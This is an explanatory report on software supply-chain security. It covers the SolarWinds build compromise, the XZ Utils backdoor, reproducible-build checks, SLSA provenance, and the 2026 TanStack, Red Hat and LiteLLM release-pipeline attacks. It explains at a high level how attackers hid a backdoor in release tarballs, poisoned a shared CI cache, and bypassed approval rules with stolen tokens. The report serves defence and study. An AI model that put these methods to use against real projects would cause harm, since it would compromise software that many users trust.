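The build output must be deterministic, or the comparison will turn up many harmless differences. Orion's probably was not, because SolarWinds' *Setting the new standard in secure software development* describes changing how the company compiled its entire product range to get deterministic results. Non-deterministic builds were normal at the time. Cybersecurity Dive quotes David Wheeler, who developed diverse double-compiling, as writing in January 2021 that almost no software was reproducible. Analysts could still have decompiled both versions and compared them function by function, which would have been slow for a routine release but easier than FireEye's search.

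Because Orion is closed-source, SolarWinds would have had to arrange the second build itself and then hold back the release until someone had explained any mismatch.

Caleb Queern of KPMG, a consulting firm that worked on the SolarWinds investigation, said in the webcast covered by Cybersecurity Dive that a second build doubles an attacker's effort, which he called impractical for most attackers most of the time. That may be true of criminals looking for an easy target, but it is less reassuring about a foreign intelligence service that had already spent more than a year on the operation before the first backdoored release. The stronger argument for a second build is that it forces such an attacker to take more risks, either by breaking into another separately guarded system unnoticed or by putting the malicious code in the repository, where reviewers can see it.

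### SolarWinds' redesigned build system

By May 2021 SolarWinds was building its software in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. It presented a fuller version of the system in a June 2022 press release. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design* (2023) describes the system in the most detail.

In that description, a standard environment builds the product using instructions stored in the code repositories. A validation environment with no internet connection then repeats the same steps, and a third environment scans the product for security problems. SolarWinds compares results across environments before each release and calls products that go through this process "consensus-attested builds". Its accounts differ on whether the third environment also does a full build, but all of them include at least two separate builds.

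Several other features would have hindered SUNSPOT:

- The system creates its build machines when it needs them and destroys them after each task. SUNSPOT relied on a server that stayed in place for months. An attacker could still tamper with the template for new machines, but that is a different target.
- Every step produces a signed record, and the next step verifies it. These records resemble the build provenance that the wider industry later standardised.
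- The system sends its logs to outside storage that nobody can edit, so an administrator who tampers with a build cannot also erase the evidence.

The rules on access apply to employees as well as intruders. No single person can access all three environments. Developers control what they build but not how the company validates it, and any change to the build steps needs a colleague's approval. A lone administrator who repeated the SUNSPOT swap in one environment would cause a mismatch when the builds were compared. Two administrators working together might avoid detection, as might someone who could alter the comparison.

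SolarWinds also had to account for differences between builds that nobody had tampered with. Its tools remove timestamps and other varying data from most files before comparing them. This does not work for the Microsoft installer packages that customers receive, which SolarWinds says it cannot build deterministically. For these, it records the hash of the package and compares the hashes of the components inside. That comparison would catch a backdoored component like the one in 2020, but it might miss malicious instructions elsewhere in the installer package, which would need a separate check.

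All of this information comes from SolarWinds, and customers cannot confirm it by rebuilding Orion themselves. They still have to trust the company, although an attacker inside it now has to compromise more than one machine. Comparing the builds also cannot detect a backdoor that a programmer hides in the source code and a colleague approves, because both builds start from that code.

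## 2021 to 2024: the XZ Utils maintainer

The XZ Utils attacker was one of the two people who ran the project, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had to hide from the people who ran the build. Someone using the name Jia Tan volunteered on the project for more than two years and earned the right to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release that contained a backdoor and signed it with their own key.

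Lasse Collin and a small group began work on the compression tool XZ Utils in 2005, and Collin later maintained it without pay. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Many other programs load its library, liblzma, including, on some systems at the time, the program that lets administrators log in remotely. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) suggests that the project also attracted the attacker because it was small, with one maintainer and about ten active people in its chat channel.

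### From a first patch to release rights

Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a settings file for text editors. A month later, Jia Tan sent a patch for an apparent reproducible-build problem, as Russ Cox records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Both patches seem harmless even in hindsight.

By April 2022 Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. That month someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar began to complain that another had still not been accepted. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a bigger role.

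The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A week later Kumar accused him of choking his own repository, and Ens suggested that he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

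Cox thinks the pressure worked, but its effect is hard to judge because Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role before the worst of the emails. An overworked maintainer might have promoted such a productive helper anyway.

By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan was adding changes to the repository without going through Collin. Jia Tan's first release was in March 2023 according to Cox's timeline, but in December 2022 according to Przymus and Durieux. In January 2024, Jia Tan gained control of the project's website by moving it to GitHub, the code-hosting service where the repository was by then.

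Other organisations accepted Jia Tan's new status without checking it. In June 2023 a newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed code that used indirect functions, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function while a program is loading. The backdoor later depended on this feature. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs by feeding programs malformed data, could not test code that used it, so Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ Utils without indirect functions. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an automated check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact for XZ Utils, and that OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted it.

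Most of what Jia Tan did was useful. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions more actively than Collin did, and reviewed other people's code reasonably well. The translations covered so many languages that Przymus and Durieux suspect Jia Tan used automatic tools. They warn that large language models could make it much easier to build a reputation this way.

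### Who was behind the names

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. The table separates what the project's records show from what investigators have inferred.

| Name | On record | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jia Tan | Contributed for over two years; made and signed both backdoored tarballs | A false name, perhaps used by a team |
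| Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens | Pressed Collin to hand over work in 2022 | Invented by the attacker to apply pressure |
| Hans Jansen | Contributed the indirect-function code; asked Debian to adopt the backdoored version | Invented by the attacker to help with the attack |

Jia Tan had emailed Richard Jones, a Red Hat programmer, about getting the new version into Fedora. On the day the attack became public, Jones (2024) said that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names.

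The evidence about the supporting accounts is circumstantial. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that some of them used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and had encryption keys dating from the day of their first post or a few days earlier. Users can replace these keys, so the accounts could have been older. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the outlet that the pattern fitted a network of fake accounts but might also be coincidence. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts, and they do not rule out that Jansen's code was a genuine improvement.

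One attempt to identify Jia Tan shows how easily time zone evidence can mislead. Each change in a repository records a time zone, and 676 of Jia Tan's changes had that of China and its neighbours, while 14 had zones further west. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, guessed that the 14 were made during visits to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied that Collin had processed many of those changes, which could have given them his own time zone. Two days after proposing the theory, Colomar traced his remaining evidence to the same kind of cause and called it a red herring.

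An intruder might also have taken over an honest maintainer's computer. Andres Freund, the programmer who discovered the backdoor, called this less likely in his announcement of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor caused. Lins and colleagues suspect a sophisticated organisation with stable funding because the operation was long and complex. The operator was still unidentified in July 2026, according to Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026).

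Jia Tan was an insider by 2024, whatever the original plan was. An AI company has the advantage of knowing its employees' real names. Lins and colleagues agree that contracts and laws may deter an employee, but they consider this protection weak because a careful attacker's actions could pass for honest mistakes.

### Two files in the repository and one outside it

Jia Tan split the backdoor between the public repository and the release tarballs. Neither part did anything without the other.

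Jia Tan added the larger part, the payload, to the repository on 23 February 2024. It was in two of several compressed files added to the project's test collection, and consisted of scrambled scripts and precompiled malicious code. Tests for a compression program need odd inputs, including deliberately damaged files. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files were handmade and had no more readable source.

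The smaller part, the trigger, was in a build script. Before compiling a program like XZ Utils, the builder runs a script called `configure`, which adapts the build to the machine. Developers generate this script with Autoconf and often put it and its helper files in the release tarball but not in the repository, so packagers expect the tarball and repository to differ. Jia Tan altered one standard helper file, `build-to-host.m4`, and put the altered copy only in the tarballs for versions 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March.

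Freund's announcement and Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explain how the parts worked together:

1. A packager at Debian or Fedora downloaded the tarball and started a normal package build.
2. The altered build script searched the test files for a marker, unscrambled the file that contained it and ran the hidden script inside.
3. That script extracted a longer one from the other test file. The longer script checked that it was running on a common type of Linux machine, with the usual compiler, in a Debian or Red Hat-style package build. If not, it stopped and the build finished normally.
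4. If the conditions were right, it edited the build instructions so that the malicious code became part of liblzma.
5. On a user's machine, the SSH server started. This is the program that accepts remote logins. It does not need liblzma itself, but Debian and Fedora had modified it to report to systemd, the program that manages services on Linux, and the library they used for this loaded liblzma.
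6. The indirect-function feature let the malicious code run very early, while the table of function addresses was still open to changes. The code replaced the address of a function that checks login signatures with the address of its own version.
7. Anyone who connected with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Other users could log in as before.

Jia Tan could do this without breaking into Debian or Fedora, because the distributions' own build machines compiled the source they were given. The SolarWinds intruders, by contrast, needed SUNSPOT to swap a file on the build server.

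A careful packager who preferred signed archives would also have chosen the ones with the complete backdoor. Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored tarballs, according to Tukaani, the website where Collin publishes information about the project. The archives that GitHub automatically makes from the repository for each release lacked the trigger, but Lins and colleagues point out that they also carry no developer's signature.

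### How the files got past review

Once Jia Tan could change the repository directly, no one else had to approve their work. They had also become one of the project's main reviewers. Lins and colleagues recommend requiring a second person's approval. That rule would have made Collin or another volunteer look at the new test files, but it would not have covered the tarball, which Jia Tan packed and uploaded separately.

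Collin was a careful reviewer. After the attack he went back through the project's changes, and Tukaani's review notes record many small faults, including a memory leak, that he had corrected in Jia Tan's work long before anyone suspected anything. His attention to detail once helped the attacker, when his comment on a setting in one of the test files gave Jia Tan an excuse to replace the file and update the backdoor's code at the same time.

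The test files were binary, so a reviewer who opened them would have seen only meaningless bytes. Freund thought that the project's tests did not use the files, which would have been a reason for suspicion, but Collin explains that the test script automatically picks up every file in the folder. The planted files were therefore plausible as tests.

On 4 March, Red Hat's systems began to report errors caused by the backdoor. The errors came from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory mistakes, and pointed to the function where the malicious code began. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March and removed the real cause the next day by replacing the two test files. In the accompanying message, Jia Tan wrote that the original files had used random data from their own machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed to make them easier to reproduce. This would have sounded like good practice to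 another programmer.

The trigger was one unfamiliar script among many in the tarball. Jia Tan had raised the helper file's version number, updated its copyright year and added some obscure lines, changes that Cox calls fairly plausible at a glance. Comparing the file with the official copy would have revealed the added lines, but packagers had no routine way to do this. A commenter in *A few relevant quotes* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, observed that nobody had written a tool to verify that a release matched its repository. The commenter added that checking only a new maintainer's first release would not help, since an attacker could wait for the second.

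After the discovery, experts disagreed about which changes were suspicious. Jia Tan had set the repository to ignore `build-to-host.m4`. Lins and colleagues treat this as an essential step in hiding the trigger. Collin considers the setting correct, because the build tools create that file automatically, so it does not belong in the repository.

### Half a second

After the first backdoored release, Jia Tan had reason to hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have removed the backdoor's route to the SSH server. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but it had not yet reached users. Jia Tan lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new XZ Utils, and Jansen lobbied Debian. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker was also aiming for a major Red Hat release due at the end of April.

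Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time on machines running Debian's development version, and he remembered some odd Valgrind errors. When he timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, it took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The backdoor caused the delay by searching through lists of function names in memory.

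The attacker had tried to frustrate this kind of investigation. The slowdown disappeared when Freund started the server by hand in the ordinary way, and the malicious code could detect some debugging tools. He compared the server's behaviour with and without the backdoor to find where it diverged, and at first concluded that someone had compromised Debian's package. He then found that the extra lines were in the original tarball but not in the repository.

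Freund privately alerted Debian and other distributors (groups that package software for Linux users) on 28 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release, and announced the discovery the next day. By then, the tampered versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone used the backdoor. Freund might have had no reason to look if the attacker's code had run faster. As with SolarWinds, the discovery depended on one unusually persistent investigation of a side effect, but here Freund could read the source and compare it with the repository.

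The review that followed covered almost three years of changes and found eight malicious ones. Collin left them in the repository's history because the files are harmless without the trigger. He published a clean version on 29 May.

### Why packagers use tarballs

If Debian and Fedora had built XZ Utils directly from the repository, the payload would have stayed inactive. But building from a separate tarball was normal. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only 10 used the archive that a hosting service generates from the repository. The rest came from tarballs that the developers had made or from another separate channel, except for 9 whose origin the researchers could not trace.

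The custom is older than modern repositories. It lets developers include manuals and a ready-made `configure` script in a tarball, so users need fewer tools to build the program. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers this difference from the repository a feature. Some developers do not publish a repository at all.

Lins and colleagues suggest several ways to ensure that the machine compiles the source that reviewers can see. A hosting service could pack the tarball automatically, following instructions stored in the repository. Developers could make their tarballs reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project already does. Distributors could build from the repository instead of from tarballs, as Arch Linux began to do for XZ Utils on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

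### Malka's test of two builds

Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, tested a way to detect the gap without asking every project to change its habits. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that NixOS usually builds from GitHub's automatic archives, but had used Jia Tan's tarball for XZ Utils. NixOS needs XZ early, when it is building its basic tools from a small seed. Building XZ from the repository requires Autoconf, which NixOS can't build without XZ. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it includes a ready-made script.

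The tarball and the repository often differ for good reasons, so comparing them file by file would raise too many false alarms. Malka instead proposed building XZ from the tarball as usual, building it again from GitHub's archive once the other tools were ready, and comparing the two copies of liblzma bit for bit. If the extra files in the tarball are only a convenience, they should not affect the compiled program.

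He first tried this on a recent, clean version of NixOS's package collection, and the copies were identical. Then he went back to the revision that contained the backdoored release. GitHub had deleted the tarball, but NixOS still had a copy in its own storage.

The copies were identical again. The hidden script activates only in Debian-style or Red Hat-style package builds, and NixOS uses neither. Its users had received software built from the tampered tarball, but without the backdoor.

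Malka then set `RPM_ARCH`, a variable that the hidden script uses to recognise a Red Hat-style build, and ran the comparison again. This time the library built from the tarball was larger, at 258K compared with 210K for the one built from the repository. It also had three new symbols, which are names that programs use to refer to functions. One of them, `_get_cpuid`, appears in published analyses of the backdoor.

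Malka set the variable only for the tarball build, so the two builds differed in more than their source, and the variable could in principle have caused a harmless difference. But the new function name links the observed difference to the backdoor, and an extra 48K of code would be hard to explain otherwise.

Malka acknowledges that the title of his article is "a little bit catchy". His check would have found nothing on NixOS as it actually was, because it detects only tampering that changes the output of the build being checked. To detect the backdoor, Debian or Fedora would have had to run the comparison under their own build conditions, where the backdoor was active.

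The method also requires reproducible packages. Malka rebuilt NixOS's core tools from 17 revisions from 2017 to 2023. XZ was reproducible every time, but in 12 revisions one or two other packages were not. GCC, for example, failed consistently until 2021. As with Thompson's compiler, a suspect program could in theory corrupt the test, because the second build relies on tools that the first copy of XZ helped to unpack. Malka thinks this would be extremely difficult.

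### Replies from other developers

A reader on the NixOS forum showed that Malka had misunderstood the format of GitHub's archives and so had given a wrong reason in his article for NixOS's use of the tarball. Malka admitted the error and promised to rewrite that part. The mistake did not affect his measurements.

An LWN commenter, mathstuf (2025), questioned whether NixOS needed the tarball, pointing out in *A smaller, more trustable tarball* that XZ also supports CMake, a build tool that does not need Autoconf. With CMake, NixOS could build XZ from the repository from the start, which would make the second build unnecessary for this package.

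In the same discussion, epa (2025) proposed that projects publish a minimal tarball for these early builds, with simpler scripts and no tests or documentation. This would be easier to audit and would have left out the test files that held the payload, although an attacker who controlled the release could have tried to hide it elsewhere.

The broadest criticism came from the commenter cen (2025), who expected in *Long battle* that making a whole operating system verifiable, starting with the lowest-level libraries, would take at least ten years. cen thought a compromised source would probably be the hardest problem. Malka's proposal is much narrower and could work one package at a time, but it does not address a compromised source.

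### Three places to look for the backdoor

What a second build can detect depends on which source each builder uses and where the attacker put the trigger. The table assumes that the builds are reproducible and that the conditions for activating the backdoor are met.

| Builds compared | Location of the trigger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarball and the same tarball | Tarball only | Match; both contain the backdoor |
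| Tarball and repository | Tarball only | Mismatch; only the tarball build contains the backdoor |
| Tarball and repository | Both | Match; both contain the backdoor |

The first of these is an ordinary rebuild check. A volunteer verifying Debian's XZ package would have rebuilt it from the tarball Debian used, in a copy of Debian's build environment. The result would have included the backdoor and matched the official package, showing only that Debian had not added the backdoor. Lins and colleagues also point out that a reproducible build from a compromised tarball does not help.

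Malka's experiment is the second case. The comparison works because the attacker kept part of the attack out of the public repository, where people might have read it. Nobody has to understand the test files or suspect Jia Tan.

The third result is predictable without an experiment. If Jia Tan had committed the altered script to the repository and the build had used it, GitHub's archive would also have included the script. Both builds would have run it and produced the same tampered library. A reproducible tarball would not have revealed the tampering either.

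This would have exposed the attacker to more risk, because the script would have been public under Jia Tan's name. Freund or a curious packager might have found it sooner. But one malicious change did survive in public view. In late February 2024, Jia Tan put a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file. It broke the check for Landlock, a Linux security feature that limits what a program can do, so XZ would be built without that protection. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop. It stayed there until people began searching Jia Tan's work for sabotage.

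## 2021 to 2026: signed build records, attacks that carried them, and mandatory rebuilds

A signature on a release shows which key signed the file, but not how the file was built. From 2021, the software industry tried to fill this gap with signed build records, called build provenance. A build service can write these records automatically, so they take a project very little effort. Rebuilding takes more, and it remained optional almost everywhere. The US government's 2021 rules for its suppliers, as Levsen describes them, required a list of each program's components but only recommended reproducible builds.

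In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid build records. That year, Debian began to require most new packages to pass a rebuild.

### How in-toto and Sigstore work

Researchers at New York University developed in-toto before anyone discovered the SolarWinds attack. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps in making a program and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step, usually a machine, signs a list of the hashes of the files it started with and the files it produced. A verifier can then check that the files from one step entered the next unchanged.

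In-toto's checks expose someone who swaps a file between build steps. They would probably have missed SUNSPOT, the malware that replaced a source file at SolarWinds and restored the original within a single step. An in-toto plan can also require two machines to perform the same step and produce the same output, but that amounts to a rebuild.

Google, Red Hat and Purdue University launched Sigstore in 2021 so that developers could sign files without having to guard a secret key for years. When an automated build uses it, the process runs like this:

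1. The build service gives the running job an identity token, a short-lived digital pass that shows which repository and script the job belongs to.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certification authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity for ten minutes.
4. The job signs the file or record and discards the private key.
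5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log, where later changes would be detectable.

Sigstore discards each signing key after use, so an intruder cannot steal it later, and a project can search Sigstore's log for signatures it did not expect. However, anyone who obtains the project's identity token while it is valid can sign as the project. Developers can use Sigstore for almost any file, including model weights.

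### What a provenance record contains

Google proposed SLSA in 2021, and the foundation OpenSSF now maintains it. The specification defines the contents of a provenance record, which uses in-toto's format, and sets requirements for the services that produce one. For a small weather program, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artifact | Name and hash of the finished file | `weather-2.1.tgz` and its SHA-256 hash |
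| Source | Repository, branch and exact version | `example/weather`, branch `main`, version `4be1c0` |
| Instructions | Build script and any settings a person chose | `release.yml`, no extra settings |
| Builder | Service that ran the build | GitHub's hosted machines |
| Run | Identifier and times of this build | Run 1842, 14:02 to 14:09 |
| Dependencies | Libraries and tools that the build fetched | List, possibly incomplete |

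The user's software checks the signature on the record and confirms that the hash matches the downloaded file. It should then compare the other fields with the user's expectations, such as that releases come only from the `main` branch. Someone has to write those expectations down. Many checks skip this comparison and accept any valid record from roughly the right place.

### Three build levels

SLSA has four build levels, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 means there is no build record, and each level above it indicates how hard it would be to forge the record or tamper with the build.

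| Level | Requirement | Attacks it is meant to stop | Attacks it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build L1 | A record exists | Mostly mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong version | Anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Changing the file after the build, or passing off a package built elsewhere as the official one | Code running inside the build may tamper with it or misuse its identity |
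| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | One build corrupting another, or forging its record | Malicious source, or an attacker who controls the build service |

L2 stops attacks such as dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an impostor package under a name that a company's build will fetch by mistake. The impostor cannot come with a record from the genuine project's repository, so a user who requires one will reject the package.

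The step from L2 to L3 matters most for insider threats. According to SLSA's maintainers, the user at L2 trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, because developers control the environment where the build runs. At L3 the user trusts the build service instead. GitHub's route to L3 requires developers to call a shared build script that they did not write, so the user must also trust whoever controls that script. An engineer on the weather program could no longer forge a record, but the script's owner might be able to.

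L3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, because SUNSPOT stayed on one server for months and altered one build after another. L3 would not have fully protected against intruders who controlled the build service. No SLSA build level requires anyone to repeat the build and compare the results.

### How a stranger took over TanStack's release pipeline

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. Developers download them from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One of the affected libraries, `@tanstack/react-router`, had roughly 12 million downloads a week, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026).

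On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each. The project's security notice, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), reports that the attacker used TanStack's own release pipeline without altering the release script. *Postmortem*, traeai's summary of TanStack's own report, confirms that the attacker did not steal an npm password. The attacker also did not need permission to change the repository.

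TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. The attack combined three known weaknesses:

1. Anyone can copy a public repository and propose a change to it. One of TanStack's automatic jobs ran code from such proposals with the main project's privileges, so the attacker's code ran as soon as they opened one.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that later jobs reuse to save time. GitHub let the untrusted job and the release job share the same cache.
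3. When the genuine release job next ran, it loaded the altered files. The code inside them read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

None of this appeared in the source code that TanStack's reviewers had approved. The release job's tests detected a problem, and both jobs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", but by then the attacker's code had already used the token.

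The packages stole passwords and keys from the computers of developers who installed them. They also published infected versions of other packages each victim maintained, so the attack spread to roughly 170 packages on npm and PyPI, Python's package registry. Some of these were from Mistral AI, a French AI company, although Hartman reports that a mistake by the attacker stopped the password-stealing code from working in those copies.

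OpenAI was among the victims. Sharma recounts in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the attacker took a limited number of credentials from some internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had compromised OpenAI's customer data or published software. Still, malicious code in a web library had reached credentials inside the company within days at most.

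### The dispute over the "Level 3" label

The malicious TanStack packages came with valid provenance records. Hartman, citing three security companies, called them the first known npm malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and many other reports described them the same way.

SLSA's maintainers reject it. They agree that the signatures were valid and that nobody could have distinguished these records from those of legitimate TanStack releases. But npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, because it does not require isolation between builds. The attack depended on a build doing three things that L3 explicitly forbids: planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the service's signing secrets, and influencing the environment of a later build.

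The maintainers have an interest in defending their specification, but its text supports them. It forbids cache poisoning, so a service that allows it does not meet the standard. The confusion is understandable because users cannot reliably tell a provenance record's level from the record itself. They need a separate list of which builders meet which level, and most people who see a valid SLSA record don't have one.

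SLSA's maintainers also argue that a true L3 service would have blocked this route. That is plausible, but a project would have to confirm that its build service isolates the cache. Moving the signing step to a protected machine would not help if the build still loaded altered libraries from a shared cache. L3 does not cover the original mistake of running a stranger's code with the project's privileges, which attackers can also exploit to steal publishing passwords.

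The signed build record correctly identified GitHub's hosted machines as the builder and gave the right TanStack repository, release script and branch. A user who checked all of these against expected values would have accepted the malicious packages. The record did not show that the packages contained only what TanStack's developers intended, because the build service could observe which job ran but not whether its code was malicious.

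The maintainers suggest an alert for any package published by a job that ended in failure, which would have caught the attack within minutes. Standard tools for verifying SLSA records do not check whether the job failed, and a more careful attacker could have avoided the alert by letting the job finish normally.

### Red Hat's one-minute branches

Three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, someone used a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 npm packages. A provenance record contained visible evidence of the attack, but nobody's software checked for it. The most detailed account, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) by the security company BoostSecurity, appeared while the attack was still unfolding and labels some of its conclusions as provisional.

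Red Hat protected the main branch of its repositories by requiring a review of every change. The attacker instead created temporary branches, each containing a counterfeit release script. Creating a branch was enough to start its script. The attacker then deleted the branches, in some cases after about a second.

npm accepted the packages because of how trusted publishing works. This feature lets a project publish with a build job's identity token instead of a password. The project tells npm which repository and script may publish, but npm checks only the script's filename, not its contents or its branch. A project can restrict the branch through an optional GitHub setting. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not used it, since npm accepted packages from branches with arbitrary names.

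The record for one of the malicious packages is still in Sigstore's public log:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Artifact | `@redhat-cloud-services/types`, version 3.6.1 |
| Repository | `RedHatInsights/frontend-components` |
| Branch | `oidc-61fff775` |
| Script | `.github/workflows/ci.yaml` |

This record is accurate. A user who required only a valid record from Red Hat's repository would have installed the package, but also requiring releases to come from the main branch would have blocked it. This makes the Red Hat attack easier to stop than TanStack's, where both the repository and the branch were correct.

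BoostSecurity thinks the attacker probably stole the maintainer's credentials from an infected computer, though it had not confirmed this. An employee could have used the same method without stealing anything. Many companies let junior staff create branches freely because a branch has no effect until someone reviews it and merges it into the main code. But if creating a branch also starts a job that can publish packages, a package can be published before anyone reviews the branch.

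In August, ten malicious versions of another npm package appeared, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

### LiteLLM and the second approver

LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from other software to many companies' AI models. Attackers compromised its releases twice in 2026, by different routes.

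LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that in March someone uploaded malicious versions of the package to PyPI while the project's public repository remained clean. Provenance helps against this kind of attack because an upload from outside the official pipeline lacks that pipeline's record, and users who require the record can refuse the upload. LiteLLM later strengthened its release process.

On 21 October the attacker went through the strengthened pipeline, which LiteLLM says "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the project's root-cause report (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to May, when a developer accidentally put a master key in a public repository. Colleagues noticed quickly and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.

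On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an internal system and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. They used the owner's privileges to run jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline fetch the program from a malicious repository instead of the official one. The first attempt failed because the change needed approvals they could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement and made the change.

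A release still needed two people. Normally an engineer starts it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

Requiring a second person is a standard defence against insiders, but the system checked only that two accounts had taken part. The device in the office would have been harder to imitate, because the attacker would have needed someone in the room. Jensen and Wang admit that the owner's token could have removed that requirement as well. They think the attacker preferred two engineers' tokens because the log entries would look less suspicious.

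The LiteLLM team noticed the malicious release about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI's copies were frozen 23 minutes later, and the last container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) were gone by 14:20 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after they appeared.

In November the project replaced its stored image-signing key with Sigstore's temporary keys. This protects against key theft and leaves a public record of each signature. The change alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the official pipeline would have signed the same malicious program with a temporary key.

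### Debian's rule of May 2026

The day before the TanStack attack, Debian's release team announced a different kind of check, telling developers that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Since 9 May, software has kept a package out of "testing", the collection that becomes Debian's next release, if the package is new and a rebuild cannot reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is.

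Debian relies on the service reproduce.debian.net for the results. When one of Debian's official machines builds a package, it writes a file listing the exact version of every tool and library present. The service uses this list to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result bit for bit with the file Debian distributes.

Some developers call this test easier than Debian's older one, which deliberately varies the build conditions. Gevers (2026) replies in his follow-up, *Re*, that the new test shows whether anyone can reproduce the packages users actually install, which is what matters to them.

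Levsen presented these figures on 9 May. "Forky" is the next Debian release and "trixie" is the current stable one. A source package contains the code for one or more installable packages.

| Release and processor type | Reproduced | Failing source packages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forky, amd64 (most PCs and servers) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky, arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| Forky, i386 (older PCs) | 97.0% | 523 |
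| Trixie, amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie security updates, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

The figure for security updates covers few packages, so it can change quickly, but users install them in a hurry. These updates also reach the stable release by a separate route that bypasses the new gate.

The rule has several exceptions. A developer who cannot fix a package can explain the problem and ask the release team to let it through. The team can exempt whole groups of packages, as it did at first for components of Debian's installer, and can ignore results from particular processor types. The 512 failing packages could also stay, because the rule blocks only new packages and those that get worse. The release team holds that every package must be reproducible, but it did not yet consider failure a reason for removal.

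Levsen described making the last few per cent of packages reproducible as a political decision rather than a technical one. He proposed that the release after forky should contain no unreproducible packages in Debian's main collection. He expected Debian's formal policy to require all packages to be reproducible in about 2027, and the release team to enforce this sooner.

### Would the rule have stopped any past attack?

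One objection to this work is that it would not have stopped any known attack on Debian. This is true of XZ Utils, the most serious recent case, because a rebuild from the tampered tarball would have matched Debian's package.

There are no other known cases, but some may have gone undetected. Debian began systematically comparing its published packages with rebuilds only in 2024. Before that, its routine checks could have missed a program altered on an official build machine. The attack on SolarWinds' build server was also unknown until FireEye analyzed the company's software.

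Debian's build machines are also a valuable target. Gevers says that only packages built on them may enter Debian's testing distribution. This rule prevents a developer from slipping in a program compiled on a laptop, but it could let the machines' administrators control almost everything Debian's users run. Rebuilding the packages elsewhere is one of the few checks on those administrators that does not depend on their own logs.

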